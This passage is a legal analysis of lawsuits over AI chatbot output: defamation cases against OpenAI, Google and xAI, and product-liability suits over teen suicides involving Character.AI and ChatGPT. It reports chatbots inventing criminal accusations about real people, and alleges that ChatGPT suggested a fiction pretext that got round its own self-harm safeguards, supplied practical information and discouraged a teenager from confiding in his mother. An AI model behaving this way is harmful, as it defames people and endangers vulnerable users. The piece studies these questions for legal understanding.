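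A reader without Riehl's special knowledge has only the general notice. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, says it lost customers who were in that position. Former customers told the company that they had canceled contracts after reading in Google search results that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. No government had ever sued the company. If these accounts are true, Google could not argue that its readers disbelieved the answer. It would have to argue that they were unreasonable to believe it, which is difficult if many of them did.

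The argument weakens further when a user passes the answer on. If Riehl had printed the accusation as news, AmmoLand's readers would not have seen the notice or the first refusal, so those warnings could not have affected how they understood the story. Riehl would have been responsible for publishing it unchecked, much like the man in Beijing who posted an AI script about a dead livestreamer. The Georgia court did not have to decide whether OpenAI would share that responsibility. OpenAI's terms told users to check answers, which would help the company more if the user was a journalist than if the user was a private person forwarding a message to a friend.

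As a system becomes more accurate, its provider can more easily show that it took care, but can less plausibly argue that no reasonable reader would believe an answer. Someone who has received 99 correct answers has good reason to believe the next one, despite the notice below it. Riehl used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not search the web and had little information about events after 2021. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, draw on current web pages and link to them, so readers have more reason to trust the summaries. A Munich court rejected Google's argument that users know not to trust AI blindly, as Connor reported for Deutsche Welle.

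### Who publishes an answer that one person sees

Defamation law requires publication, which means communicating the statement to at least one person other than its subject. Walters argued that OpenAI met this requirement when ChatGPT gave the accusation to Riehl.

In an early motion to dismiss, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT's output was not a publication, Haynes Boone reports. The argument makes most sense if the user is the author and ChatGPT is a drafting tool. A novelist who writes a false sentence about a neighbor and shows it to nobody has not published it, and neither has the maker of the word processor. That comparison would have been reasonable if Riehl had asked for a made-up scandal about Walters, but he asked for a summary of a real document, and the accusation was new to him. OpenAI's system gave information to a user, which looks like communication even though no employee read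 the output.

The Gwinnett County Superior Court denied the motion in January 2024, but its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* gives no reasons. OpenAI did not raise publication as a separate ground when it later moved for summary judgment. *Walters* therefore contains no reasoned ruling on whether a provider publishes an answer by giving it to the person who asked for it.

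A claimant's own prompts are also less useful in defamation cases than in copyright cases. GEMA could prove copying by asking ChatGPT for lyrics itself, but a defamation claimant has to find someone else who received the false accusation. That can be difficult because a chatbot generates each answer afresh, as Riehl and Walters found when they tried to reproduce the accusation. The provider's logs may be the only record of what other users saw.

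### The argument in later cases

Google has since relied on *Walters* or on similar arguments about warnings, but so far without ending a case:

| Case | Latest step | Result on warnings |
|---|---|---|
| *Starbuck v. Meta* | The parties settled in August 2025 | No ruling |
| *LTL LED v. Google* (Wolf River) | A federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's courts in January 2026 | No ruling in that decision |
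| *Starbuck v. Google* | A Delaware judge refused to dismiss it in July 2026 | Left until there is evidence |
| *Keene v. Google* | Part of the claim survived in September 2026, and Keene amended his complaint in October | Whether a warning appeared is in dispute |

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over 22 statements that its AI tools produced between August and October 2025. They included false accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google argued that Starbuck had not identified who received the statements, and that its warnings prevented any reasonable reader from relying on what the tools said. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) rejected both arguments at this stage.

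Judge Adams found *Walters* of little help because the Georgia court ruled after both sides had gathered evidence. Starbuck's complaint did not mention a warning, so the judge could not tell what any warning said, how prominent it was or who saw it. She also noted that Delaware law does not require a recipient to have believed the statement. Riehl's disbelief, which was half of the Georgia court's first ground, would therefore not decide a Delaware case. A warning could still matter in Delaware if it changed how a reasonable reader would understand the answer.

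To show publication, Starbuck relied on two people who had approached him about the statements, one of whom seemed to believe that Starbuck had taken part in the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol. He also relied on an answer from Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck called the system unreliable and then asked the court to believe it. In another answer, the AI seemed to admit that its makers had deliberately biased it against Starbuck, but Google suggested that manipulative prompts had produced that answer. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this "sensational" way of proving actual malice.

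Google's objection is a version of the user-prompt defense, applied to the evidence instead of the defamatory statements. Google is probably right that these answers prove little by themselves, because a chatbot can invent a confession or a precise number as easily as a lawsuit. The judge accepted them only because a Delaware claimant has to show at first that success is possible, not probable. Google's records could now provide the actual figure in place of the chatbot's.

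Starbuck's complaints to Google are better evidence of fault. He had been contacting the company publicly since 2023 and wrote to its legal department twice in the weeks before the first of the 22 statements. If those letters identified the same falsehoods and the responsible staff ignored them, he would have the kind of evidence that Walters lacked. The judge had not seen the letters, so this too is still unproven.

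The federal case in Illinois raises a harder question about notice. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, says Google's AI Overviews falsely described him as a murderer serving a life sentence. He complained in May 2025 and alleges that Google apologized privately. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that his amended complaint adds statements from June to September 2026. One again says he is serving a life sentence, and another calls him a former "drug-dealing kingpin". His 2025 complaint is good evidence that Google knew about the life-sentence error, but it did not necessarily alert Google to the "kingpin" claim. A provider that blocks one false statement may still produce another about the same person. Google had not responded to the amended complaint by mid-October.

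Wolf River's case could test how much the warnings matter when customers say they acted on what they read. The January ruling decided only that Google had tried to move the case to federal court too late, according to Mealey's *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026). Unlike Walters, who had suffered no loss, Wolf River claimed more than $24 million in damages.

*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) describes two lawsuits over subtler errors. The claimants say that AI summaries exaggerated allegations in real documents, a complaint people often make about newspapers. Riehl recognized a story about his friend as false because almost everything in it was wrong. A reader would find it much harder to notice that a summary has turned a real but minor allegation into a serious one, and a general warning would not show where the exaggeration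 was.

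## The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

A German court gave far less weight to readers' doubts than the Georgia court had in *Walters*. On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court I, which also decided the two song cases, ordered Google to stop spreading false claims about two local publishers in its AI Overviews. The judgment (LG München I, 2026) treated the summaries as Google's own statements, even though Google's software had generated them from other people's web pages in response to a search.

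### How the summaries confused the companies

The first publisher runs an online shop called Verlagshaus24. The second, which the first owns, publishes books and magazines about technology and history under the name GeraMond. On January 20, 2026, a search for "Verlagshaus24" and "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam") produced a summary that began with "Yes". It described a company known for dubious practices that trapped customers in subscriptions, demanded money they had already paid and changed its name to avoid being traced. It also advised readers not to pay unjustified bills and to consult a lawyer. Six days later, another search produced a new accusation that the company billed people for "Premium Gold packages" after phone calls they could not remember.

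LG München I reproduced both summaries in its judgment. In each, Google's system confused the publishers with two other companies, Medienverlag 24 and SEO Dienstleistungs-GmbH. The second summary gave Medienverlag24 as another name for Verlagshaus24. Both summaries cited a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers. The publishers submitted a sworn statement that they had no connection with the other companies. The similar names probably led the system to treat the companies as one, so it could turn the law firm's account of someone else's bills into an accusation against Verlagshaus24.

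Unlike ChatGPT in the *Walters* case, Google's system had real pages to work from, but it combined them incorrectly. Google also submitted customer reviews that offered a possible basis for some of the accusations. Reviewers complained about poor service and about subscriptions they had paid for but not received. The court did not accept anonymous reviews as proof, and none of the reviews described customers subscribing unknowingly.

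The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they used. A search on February 10 still produced a similar summary, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. Later, the same search terms produced a summary that warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

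### Why the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements

German law allows people and companies to demand an injunction against an "interferer" (*Störer*) who violates their rights, whether or not the interferer was at fault. A direct interferer causes the violation, while an indirect one contributes to it. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, normally treats a search engine as an indirect interferer, so the operator has to act only after someone notifies it of a specific violation that is obvious at first glance. A search engine becomes directly responsible if it adopts the content as its own, which depends on how a reasonable average user would understand the page.

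Google relied on this rule. It argued that it only displayed other people's information, and that the complaints had not revealed an obvious violation because it could not know whether the companies were connected.

The court gave two main reasons for treating the summaries as Google's own statements. First, Google's system had written and arranged them in its own words and structure. It had answered "yes", listed the supposed features of the scam and added advice, instead of showing links with short excerpts. Second, the court held that Google was responsible for the result because only Google could influence the AI feature and its algorithms.

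The second reason, which the court considered more important, was that the summaries contained claims found in none of the linked pages. No source connected the publishers with the other companies or accused them of frequently changing their names, so Google was not merely passing on someone else's statements.

The court then explained why the search engine rule did not fit AI Overviews. That rule exists partly because an operator cannot investigate every page it lists and usually has no contact with the authors. But to check a summary, Google only had to compare it with the pages its system had used. The Federal Court of Justice had also worried that stricter duties would threaten search engines, without which the web would be practically unusable. The Munich court did not think AI Overviews were indispensable, because ordinary links already make the web usable. Google argued at the hearing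 that liability would make AI in search impossible, but it offered no evidence.

Finally, the search engine rule would have left the publishers with no remedy for some errors. They could not sue the law firm over accusations it had never made against them. If Google had to correct only obvious errors, they would also have had no remedy against Google for errors that took some research to detect. This argument is strongest when the system has invented something, because if a summary accurately repeats a lie from a website, the victim can at least sue the website.

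The other reasons are not limited to invented claims. Almost every AI Overview uses its own words and structure, so the first reason could make Google responsible even for an accurate summary of a false page. The court moved toward that result when it held that Google had adopted the complaints in customer reviews by rewriting them. But it did not clearly require Google to check every summary in advance. Because the publishers had complained twice, the ruling is also consistent with a duty that begins only after a complaint. The court did refuse to limit that duty to obvious errors.

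The court also refused Google the hosting exemption in the EU's Digital Services Act, as it later refused Suno, because Google did more than store other people's content. The exemption would have been of limited use against this claim anyway, because it still allows courts to order a service to stop a violation, and the publishers wanted an injunction rather than damages. The court only ordered Google to stop repeating particular falsehoods. The order is not limited to Germany, and Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

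The publishers did not win on every point. The court refused to ban the claim that they worked with a debt collection agency, because the claim was not damaging enough to require Google to prove it and the publishers had not shown it to be false. It also refused to ban a claim that they sold subscriptions dishonestly and collected debts, which it said appeared in neither summary. That reasoning is hard to follow, since the last sentence of the first summary warned readers about Verlagshaus24 and described a "known" scheme of exactly this kind.

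### Readers who could have checked the links

Google argued that because its summaries linked to their sources, reasonable users would understand that the information came from other people. At the hearing, its lawyers added that users can check a summary against the linked pages and know they have to, because nobody should trust AI blindly.

The links did not help Google defend the false connection between the companies, because the linked pages did not contain it. The court also rejected the argument more generally. It accepted that users might be able to check the answer and might know that they should, but held that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could disprove it with further research. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper headlines and short previews of online articles. A headline can be unlawful if it makes a complete false claim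 by itself, even if the article corrects it.

The summaries also made complete claims and, according to the court, contained no hint that they might be unreliable, so readers had little reason to check them. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to read all the linked pages anyway. This is a good answer to Google, which offers the summaries to make searching easier.

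The label "Übersicht mit KI" (AI Overview) told readers that AI had produced the text, and a menu offered further explanations, but the court treated neither as a warning. Under its reasoning, a prominent notice beside a specific doubtful claim might still change how people understand that claim. A general notice would be less likely to help in Munich than it was in Georgia, because the Munich court did not think it enough that users usually know they should check. Someone deciding whether to order a magazine from Verlagshaus24 would also have lacked the inside knowledge that led Riehl, the journalist in *Walters*, to doubt ChatGPT.

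### What the word "scam" contributed

A user who adds "scam" to a company's name invites an answer about fraud. The word probably also led Google's system to pages that warn about scams, including the law firm's article. In the earlier notation, the query *z* influenced which document *d* the system retrieved. A search for the shop's delivery times might not have produced the false accusations.

The court mentioned the query but did not treat it as a reason to shift responsibility to the user. When Google objected that the publishers' request for an injunction did not specify the search terms, the court answered that the terms were unnecessary. It noted that Google's own autocomplete had suggested "Betrugsmasche" to people who entered the company's name, and Google did not dispute this. The court later said the case was about Google's answer, not the query or the suggested word. It did not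 discuss whether a user who thought of the word without help would share responsibility.

The autocomplete suggestion makes the user-prompt defense especially weak here, because Google supplied half of the query. UTS (2026) describes a user who receives the false summary after taking "the advice" of autocomplete. In 2013, the Federal Court of Justice held a search engine responsible in principle for its suggestions, though generally only once it knows of a possible violation. The court reached that decision after considering an argument Google could also make here, that its suggestions reflect what other people have searched for.

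Even without autocomplete, the word "scam" should not make the user responsible for the answer. A person who asks whether a company is a scam has not accused it of anything. The system could have answered "no", and the same words later produced a much better summary, which distinguished the publisher from the dubious company. The query also contained none of the details about phone calls, unpaid services or changes of name. If the word were enough to shift responsibility, Google would escape liability when a false answer is most likely to drive away a customer, since people often search for such terms before they buy.

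The query could still matter in other ways. Perhaps few people search for a company together with the word "scam", which could reduce any damages the claimant seeks. Some prompts also differ from a search for information about a real company. A user who asks for a made-up scandal can change what the answer means, and a user who enters a complete false accusation and asks the system to translate it has supplied the harmful content.

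### Grok's answer about Campact

Eight months before the Google judgment, a court in Hamburg held Elon Musk's company xAI responsible for a false statement by its chatbot, Grok. On August 6, 2025, Grok's own account on the social network X replied to a German user with a list of organizations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. The reply listed Campact, a campaign organization, and claimed that a large share of its money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money.

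On September 23, 2025, LG Hamburg (2025) issued an interim injunction against xAI. The court held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on an account it operated, even though AI had written the text. The court thought users would give Grok's statements particular weight because Grok described them as based on facts. A provider that advertises its chatbot's accuracy will therefore find it harder to argue that users should not believe what the chatbot says.

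The Hamburg order is a few pages long and does not discuss what the user had asked. The Hamburg court also had an easier question to answer than the Munich court, because Grok posted its reply publicly under its own name, where people who had asked nothing could read it. This made the account look much like that of any other speaker, so the order is weaker evidence about private conversations with a chatbot. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* also notes that xAI had the burden of showing that the claim was true but submitted nothing to do so.

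### The Berlin ruling for Google

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took nearly the opposite view of AI Overviews. A perfume company objected that Google's AI features listed cheap imitations of its perfumes, with links to the imitators' sites, when users entered requests such as "name scent twins of" followed by a brand name. The company argued that Google was using its trademarks to advertise these products.

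LG Berlin II (2026) rejected the application on June 1, 2026. It regarded the feature as only a new format for search results, which an average user would understand as a summary of other people's content. It also found that Google did not determine what the answer contained, and that this depended entirely on which published information matched the user's query according to the patterns the AI had recognized.

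The rulings conflict partly because they involve different areas of law. The perfume company had to show that Google used the trademarks in its own commercial communication, as Getty had to in London. People can receive a list of imitation perfumes from Google without thinking that Google sells them. The company also did not argue that the lists were false, or that Google had ignored a complaint about someone else's violation. But the publishers had complained about claims that no website had made.

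The two courts still disagree about who controls the answer. The Munich court held Google responsible because only Google could influence the algorithms, while the Berlin court reasoned that websites and the user's query determined the content in the same kind of system. The Berlin court reasonably noted that nothing suggested Google favored its advertisers, but a company can control a system without favoring anyone. Google decides how its software selects pages and how the model summarizes them, and either decision can lead to a faulty summary. The Berlin court's reasoning works best when the answer accurately reports its sources, and it cannot account for a claim that appears in none of them.

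Google had also won an earlier case in Frankfurt, but for a different reason. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 a court there dismissed an application by plastic surgeons over an AI Overview about penis enlargement, because the text was not false when read as a whole. The judges thought an incorrect overview might violate competition law.

### The appeal and a later order in Aachen

Because the Munich judgment was an interim ruling, the publishers only had to make their case credible, partly with a sworn statement. Google said on June 12, 2026, that it would appeal (Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026). The company told MediaPost that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not how AI Overviews generally display web content (MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims*).

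The range of errors Google is responsible for depends on which of the court's reasons is upheld on appeal. If Google is responsible only for claims missing from its sources, it could reduce its risk by checking summaries against the pages they cite. If it is responsible for everything its system puts into its own words, it would also have to consider whether those pages are true. An appeals court could uphold the injunction on the first basis without deciding the second.

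Another German court has followed the Munich judgment. In August 2026, a doctor learned that when someone searched for his name and "Freistellung" (suspension from work), Google's conversational AI Mode described him as suspended and criminally convicted. Those facts were about another former professor. Google refused to act on his complaint, and a lawyer's letter also failed. The Aachen Regional Court banned the statements on September 24 (Pfitzer, 2026, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*). The query mentioned a suspension but not a conviction, so the system had again added a serious accusation that the user had not made.

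The Aachen court relied heavily on Google's knowledge of the error. It said that if Google had entered the doctor's objections into its own AI, it would have learned that the statements were false. That check is questionable, since ChatGPT's response to Riehl described the complaint it had invented as apparently genuine. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich court suggested, would be more reliable.

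The Federal Court of Justice may eventually have to resolve the disagreement, but interim cases like the publishers' cannot reach that court. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* reports that in May 2026 an appeals court in Hamm found similar responsibility under unfair competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. A decision in that case could affect how German courts treat AI answers generally, although the rules on competition and reputation differ.

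## Garcia, Raine and the lawsuits over harmful advice

The most serious lawsuits against chatbot providers concern people who died. In one of them, OpenAI has blamed the user's "misuse" of ChatGPT, which is the product liability version of the defense that the user who wrote the prompt is responsible. Before considering that defense, a court has to decide whether a chatbot is a product. A federal court in Florida faced that question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

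### Garcia and the chatbot as a product

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots can imitate fictional characters. He had become attached to one modeled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. In their last exchange, he asked what would happen if he came home to her right away, and the chatbot replied, "please do my sweet king". His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024.

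According to Rinkerman (2026), in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, the company made two main arguments for dismissal. It argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, bars claims over harmful words, as it had barred earlier lawsuits over songs, films and video games. It also argued that product liability law does not apply to a service or to ideas.

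In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She accepted that words and ideas are generally not products. For that reason, another court had dismissed a mother's claim that the video game *Mortal Kombat* had inspired a player to stab her son. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product when a Lyft driver hit someone, because the claim concerned a defect in the app. Judge Conway held that Character.AI was a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it. In her view, the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects.

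On this reasoning, the company gains little by pointing out that Sewell wrote half of the conversation, because Garcia is complaining about how the app treats a user like him. But a chatbot's design is hard to separate from the ideas it expresses. Garcia alleged that the chatbots' human-like manner was a defect because it led her son to take their words too seriously. That manner is a design choice, but users encounter it only through the chatbots' words.

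The judge was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, and she left the question open, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). She also allowed a claim that the company had failed to warn of the app's dangers to proceed. Garcia had alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of them. In *Walters*, the court considered how ChatGPT's warnings affected the person reading the answer, but a warning about an app used by a child may have to reach a parent who never sees the conversation.

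Google stayed in the case as the alleged maker of a component because Garcia said it had contributed the technology behind the chatbots and helped build it into the app. The Florida court also denied, for now, the founders' motion challenging its jurisdiction over them.

Judge Conway did not find that the app was defective, that it caused Sewell's death, or that his own conduct was irrelevant. In July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal immediately. The parties announced a settlement on January 7, 2026, but disclosed few of its terms. As a result, no appeals court has reviewed her reasoning, and judges elsewhere are free to reject it.

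### The design allegations in Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. Their original *Complaint* (2025) brings claims for defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence.

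In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), Adam Raine's family describe a product built to keep people talking. They allege that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, stored personal details from earlier conversations, wrote as if it had feelings, readily agreed with users and invited them to continue. By March 2025, they say, Adam was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT.

The Raines also object to the rules OpenAI gave ChatGPT. Until May 2024, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promotes or depicts self-harm. The Raines allege that new guidelines, called the Model Spec, replaced this rule with an instruction to "take extra care". The Model Spec still required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm instructions, but it also required ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" and not ask users what they meant.

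The Raines also draw on OpenAI's copyright litigation. In June 2025 OpenAI told the New York court where the *Times* is suing it that ChatGPT learns to stop before giving certain answers, such as copyrighted text, "even if it theoretically could" give them. The Raines cite the transcript to argue that OpenAI could have had ChatGPT end dangerous conversations in the same way. A provider that describes its filters to defeat a copyright claim can therefore help a different claimant prove that a safer design was feasible. But recognizing a request for a book's full text is easier than judging whether a teenager is in danger.

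### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. It called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it, Carrier Management reports. According to TechSpot, the company attributed the harm, at least in part, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". It also relied on its terms of service, which forbid users from seeking advice about self-harm or bypassing safeguards.

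Davies (2025), in *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot*, and The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* report further parts of the answer. On several points the two sides give different accounts of the same months:

| Point | The Raines | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but ChatGPT never ended a conversation | ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times |
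| Safeguards | ChatGPT itself offered to continue if he was asking for a story | He disguised his intentions and worked around the filters |
| Age | ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16 | Users under 18 need a parent's consent |
| Other people | ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his mother | He told ChatGPT that people had ignored his requests for help |
| Earlier history | ChatGPT turned from a homework aid into his closest confidant | He had shown risk factors for several years before he used it |

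In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the family quoted only selected parts of the chats. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, but the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed, so much of this dispute may become public. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

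### Foreseeable misuse

Under California law, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses or misuses it in a reasonably foreseeable way. A design can also be defective because its risks outweigh its benefits, and the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits are greater. Under the state's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defense only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it, which makes it the sole cause of the harm.

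OpenAI will find it hard to meet that standard. Its terms prohibit self-harm requests because it expected some users to make them, and it trained ChatGPT to send those users to crisis lines. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that safeguards might fail in longer conversations. The family alleges that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o scored 100 percent on handling requests for self-harm instructions when given single questions, but only 73.5 percent in longer conversations. The tests with longer conversations may have been harder in other ways, so the difference does not measure the effect of length alone, but it is evidence that the failure was foreseeable.

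More narrowly, OpenAI could concede that suicidal users were foreseeable but argue that Adam Raine's persistence and deception were not. The strength of that argument depends on how often the full transcripts show him misleading ChatGPT, and whether its worst answers resulted from that deception.

The breach of terms adds little to this defense. Strict product liability does not depend on a contract, and a dangerous use does not become unforeseeable because the manufacturer's terms forbid it. In California, a minor can generally cancel a contract. The parental consent rule would help OpenAI more if it had not known Adam's age, but the family says ChatGPT had stored it.

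### Comparative fault

A user's misuse could reduce what OpenAI has to pay even if OpenAI should have foreseen it. California divides responsibility by percentage of fault, even in strict product liability cases. If a jury set the damages at $10 million and found the user 30 percent at fault, the provider would owe at most $7 million. Some other states are harsher on claimants, including Florida, which since 2023 has generally denied damages to anyone more than half to blame.

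According to Particle's *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*, OpenAI's defenses include comparative fault. A jury would judge Adam by the care expected of a minor of his age, intelligence and experience. His parents' conduct could also matter, because a parent's negligence can reduce that parent's damages for a child's death.

It is debatable whether a suicide should count as the user's fault. New Jersey's Supreme Court held in 1988 that a hospital could not blame a suicidal patient for the act it had a duty to prevent. The Raines could argue that a safeguard against self-harm creates a similar duty. OpenAI could reply that the hospital had taken the patient into its care, while Adam had only opened an account. The family alleges that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, which would make the two situations more alike, but a confidant, unlike a hospital, has no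 power to keep someone safe.

### Causation

The Raines must show that ChatGPT's design was a substantial factor in Adam's death. It need not have been the only cause, so his history of suicidal thoughts does not defeat the claim by itself. A company whose product harms a vulnerable person cannot avoid liability by arguing that a less vulnerable person would have been unharmed. But that history makes it harder to prove that Adam would have lived if OpenAI had designed ChatGPT differently.

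OpenAI can also rely on older California decisions, which have treated suicide as an independent cause that ends a careless defendant's liability unless the defendant's conduct produced an impulse the person could not control. In 1988 the state's Supreme Court held that pastors who had counseled a suicidal young man had no general legal duty to prevent his death. These precedents are a more serious obstacle for the Raines than OpenAI's terms of service.

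In the pastors' case, the parents mainly wanted to hold counselors liable for failing to prevent a suicide, whereas the Raines say ChatGPT gave Adam practical help and encouragement. The family also alleges that OpenAI knowingly released an unsafe product, and courts have been more willing to hold defendants liable for a suicide when their wrongdoing was intentional. It is still unclear how the older rule applies to strict liability for a chatbot.

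Since January 2026, California law has barred AI companies from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that other people were at fault, so a defense based on the user's prompt remains available.

### Misuse or a defect?

A safeguard against self-harm protects the same person who is trying to get past it. A lock is different because it protects its owner from other people, and a burglar who picks it does not show that it was defective. If OpenAI could call every successful attempt to get past its safeguards misuse, it would be responsible only for the users who need them least, those who accepted the first refusal.

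A child-resistant medicine bottle is a closer comparison. A child who opens one has not misused it, because US regulators have young children try to open the packaging. A bottle can pass if up to a fifth of the children open it, so one opened bottle does not prove a defect. For a chatbot, a court would need to know how easily users get past the safeguard, how often they succeed, and whether a better one was available.

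On the family's account, Adam did not need much skill to get past ChatGPT's safeguards. In March 2025 ChatGPT told him it could help if he was asking for fiction. It resisted his next question but continued when he said he was building a character. If a system suggests the excuse that defeats its own safeguard, the user's reliance on it is weak evidence of misuse.

The user's earlier messages also matter. When a stranger falsely claims to be writing a novel, ChatGPT has no particular reason to doubt the claim, and it is a real deception. But Adam had already told ChatGPT repeatedly that he was suicidal, and a design that weighed those messages together with the new claim might have recognized it as false. According to the family, ChatGPT told him in the final conversation that it knew what he was asking. If that quotation is fair in context, deception does not explain the answer he received.

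ChatGPT's more than 100 referrals to help are evidence that OpenAI took care, but they also suggest that the system detected the danger many times and continued the conversation. OpenAI can defend continuing, because ending the conversation may leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to, and refusing every mention of suicide would fail novelists, students and people who want support. Those are good reasons to continue a conversation, but they do not explain why ChatGPT would supply practical information. The family's claim is stronger when it concerns the practical information than when it treats any continued conversation as a defect.

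### Section 230 and free speech

Particle also lists Section 230, which protects services that carry other people's content, among OpenAI's defenses. The law professor Ryan Calo told the Daily Journal that Section 230 does not apply, because OpenAI itself publishes ChatGPT's output. A provider could answer that the user's prompt and the authors of the training data supplied the content. This is the user-prompt defense again, which is strongest when a chatbot repeats text the user pasted in and weak when it composes advice the user did not have.

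Claims about a product's design may avoid Section 230. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue Snap over a feature that displayed a user's speed, after young men died in a car that had reached more than 100 miles an hour. Although the driver was reckless, the claim still concerned the feature's design rather than the publication of his posts.

In the *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles Superior Court ruled that social media platforms were not products, but let a negligence claim proceed despite Section 230 and the First Amendment. OpenAI similarly calls ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If a judge accepted that description, the Raines could lose their strict liability claims but still try to prove negligence, as Liang had to in Hangzhou.

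Two older California cases show how courts could rule on the free speech argument. In 1975 the state's Supreme Court held a radio station liable after teenagers racing to find its disc jockey, who was giving away prizes, forced another driver off the road. In 1988 an appeals court rejected, partly on First Amendment grounds, a lawsuit that blamed Ozzy Osbourne's songs for a young man's suicide. The station was urging its audience to act at that moment, while Osbourne had recorded the same songs for every listener. A chatbot's answer to one person in a crisis seems closer to the broadcast, though a general discussion of death in literature would deserve more protection.

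### The coordinated California cases

In San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy joined *Raine* with 11 other lawsuits in an order dated February 3, 2026. OpenAI supported this, and the Raines opposed it. Murphy paused all the cases, including any challenges to the complaints, until a new judge took over, which delayed a ruling on whether the claims were legally valid.

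Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents many of the claimants, filed four more lawsuits with co-counsel in October and expected them to join the coordinated cases, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). As of their October 18 report, the coordinated cases had produced no known ruling on misuse, Section 230 or the First Amendment.

### Medical advice

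Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor sued OpenAI in California in 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs.

Misuse is a weak defense here because asking about symptoms is an ordinary use of a chatbot. OpenAI would do better to argue that the pastor should not have relied on the answer, since its terms tell users not to treat output as their only source of facts. Such warnings helped in *Walters* because the reader had not believed the accusation. If the pastor stayed home because of what ChatGPT told him, he did believe it, and the question is whether that was reasonable. An adult who ignores severe symptoms may bear part of the fault, but less if the chatbot discounted those symptoms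 or discouraged him from seeing a doctor.

He also has to deal with a 1991 precedent in which a federal appeals court ruled that the publisher of a mushroom guide was not liable to two readers who relied on it and became severely ill. The court said that the ideas in a book are not a product, but it suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed for might be one. A chatbot that answers questions about one patient's symptoms is in some ways like the book and in some ways like the software.

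### The state lawsuits

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Florida had sued the company in June. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. Their examples include dangerous medical advice and conversations that encouraged delusions, violence or suicide.

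A user's prompts matter much less to these claims because a state that accuses a company of deceptive advertising generally does not have to prove that one answer caused one death. The state can therefore avoid much of the dispute over causation and fault in *Raine*. The states also allege that some of ChatGPT's safeguards are easy to get around. OpenAI argues in its defense in *Raine* that Adam got past the filters, but in the states' cases, a filter that children can easily get past would be evidence that the company exaggerated how safe ChatGPT is. OpenAI could respond that it never promised perfect safeguards, and the result may depend on what it told parents.

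### When the user harms someone else

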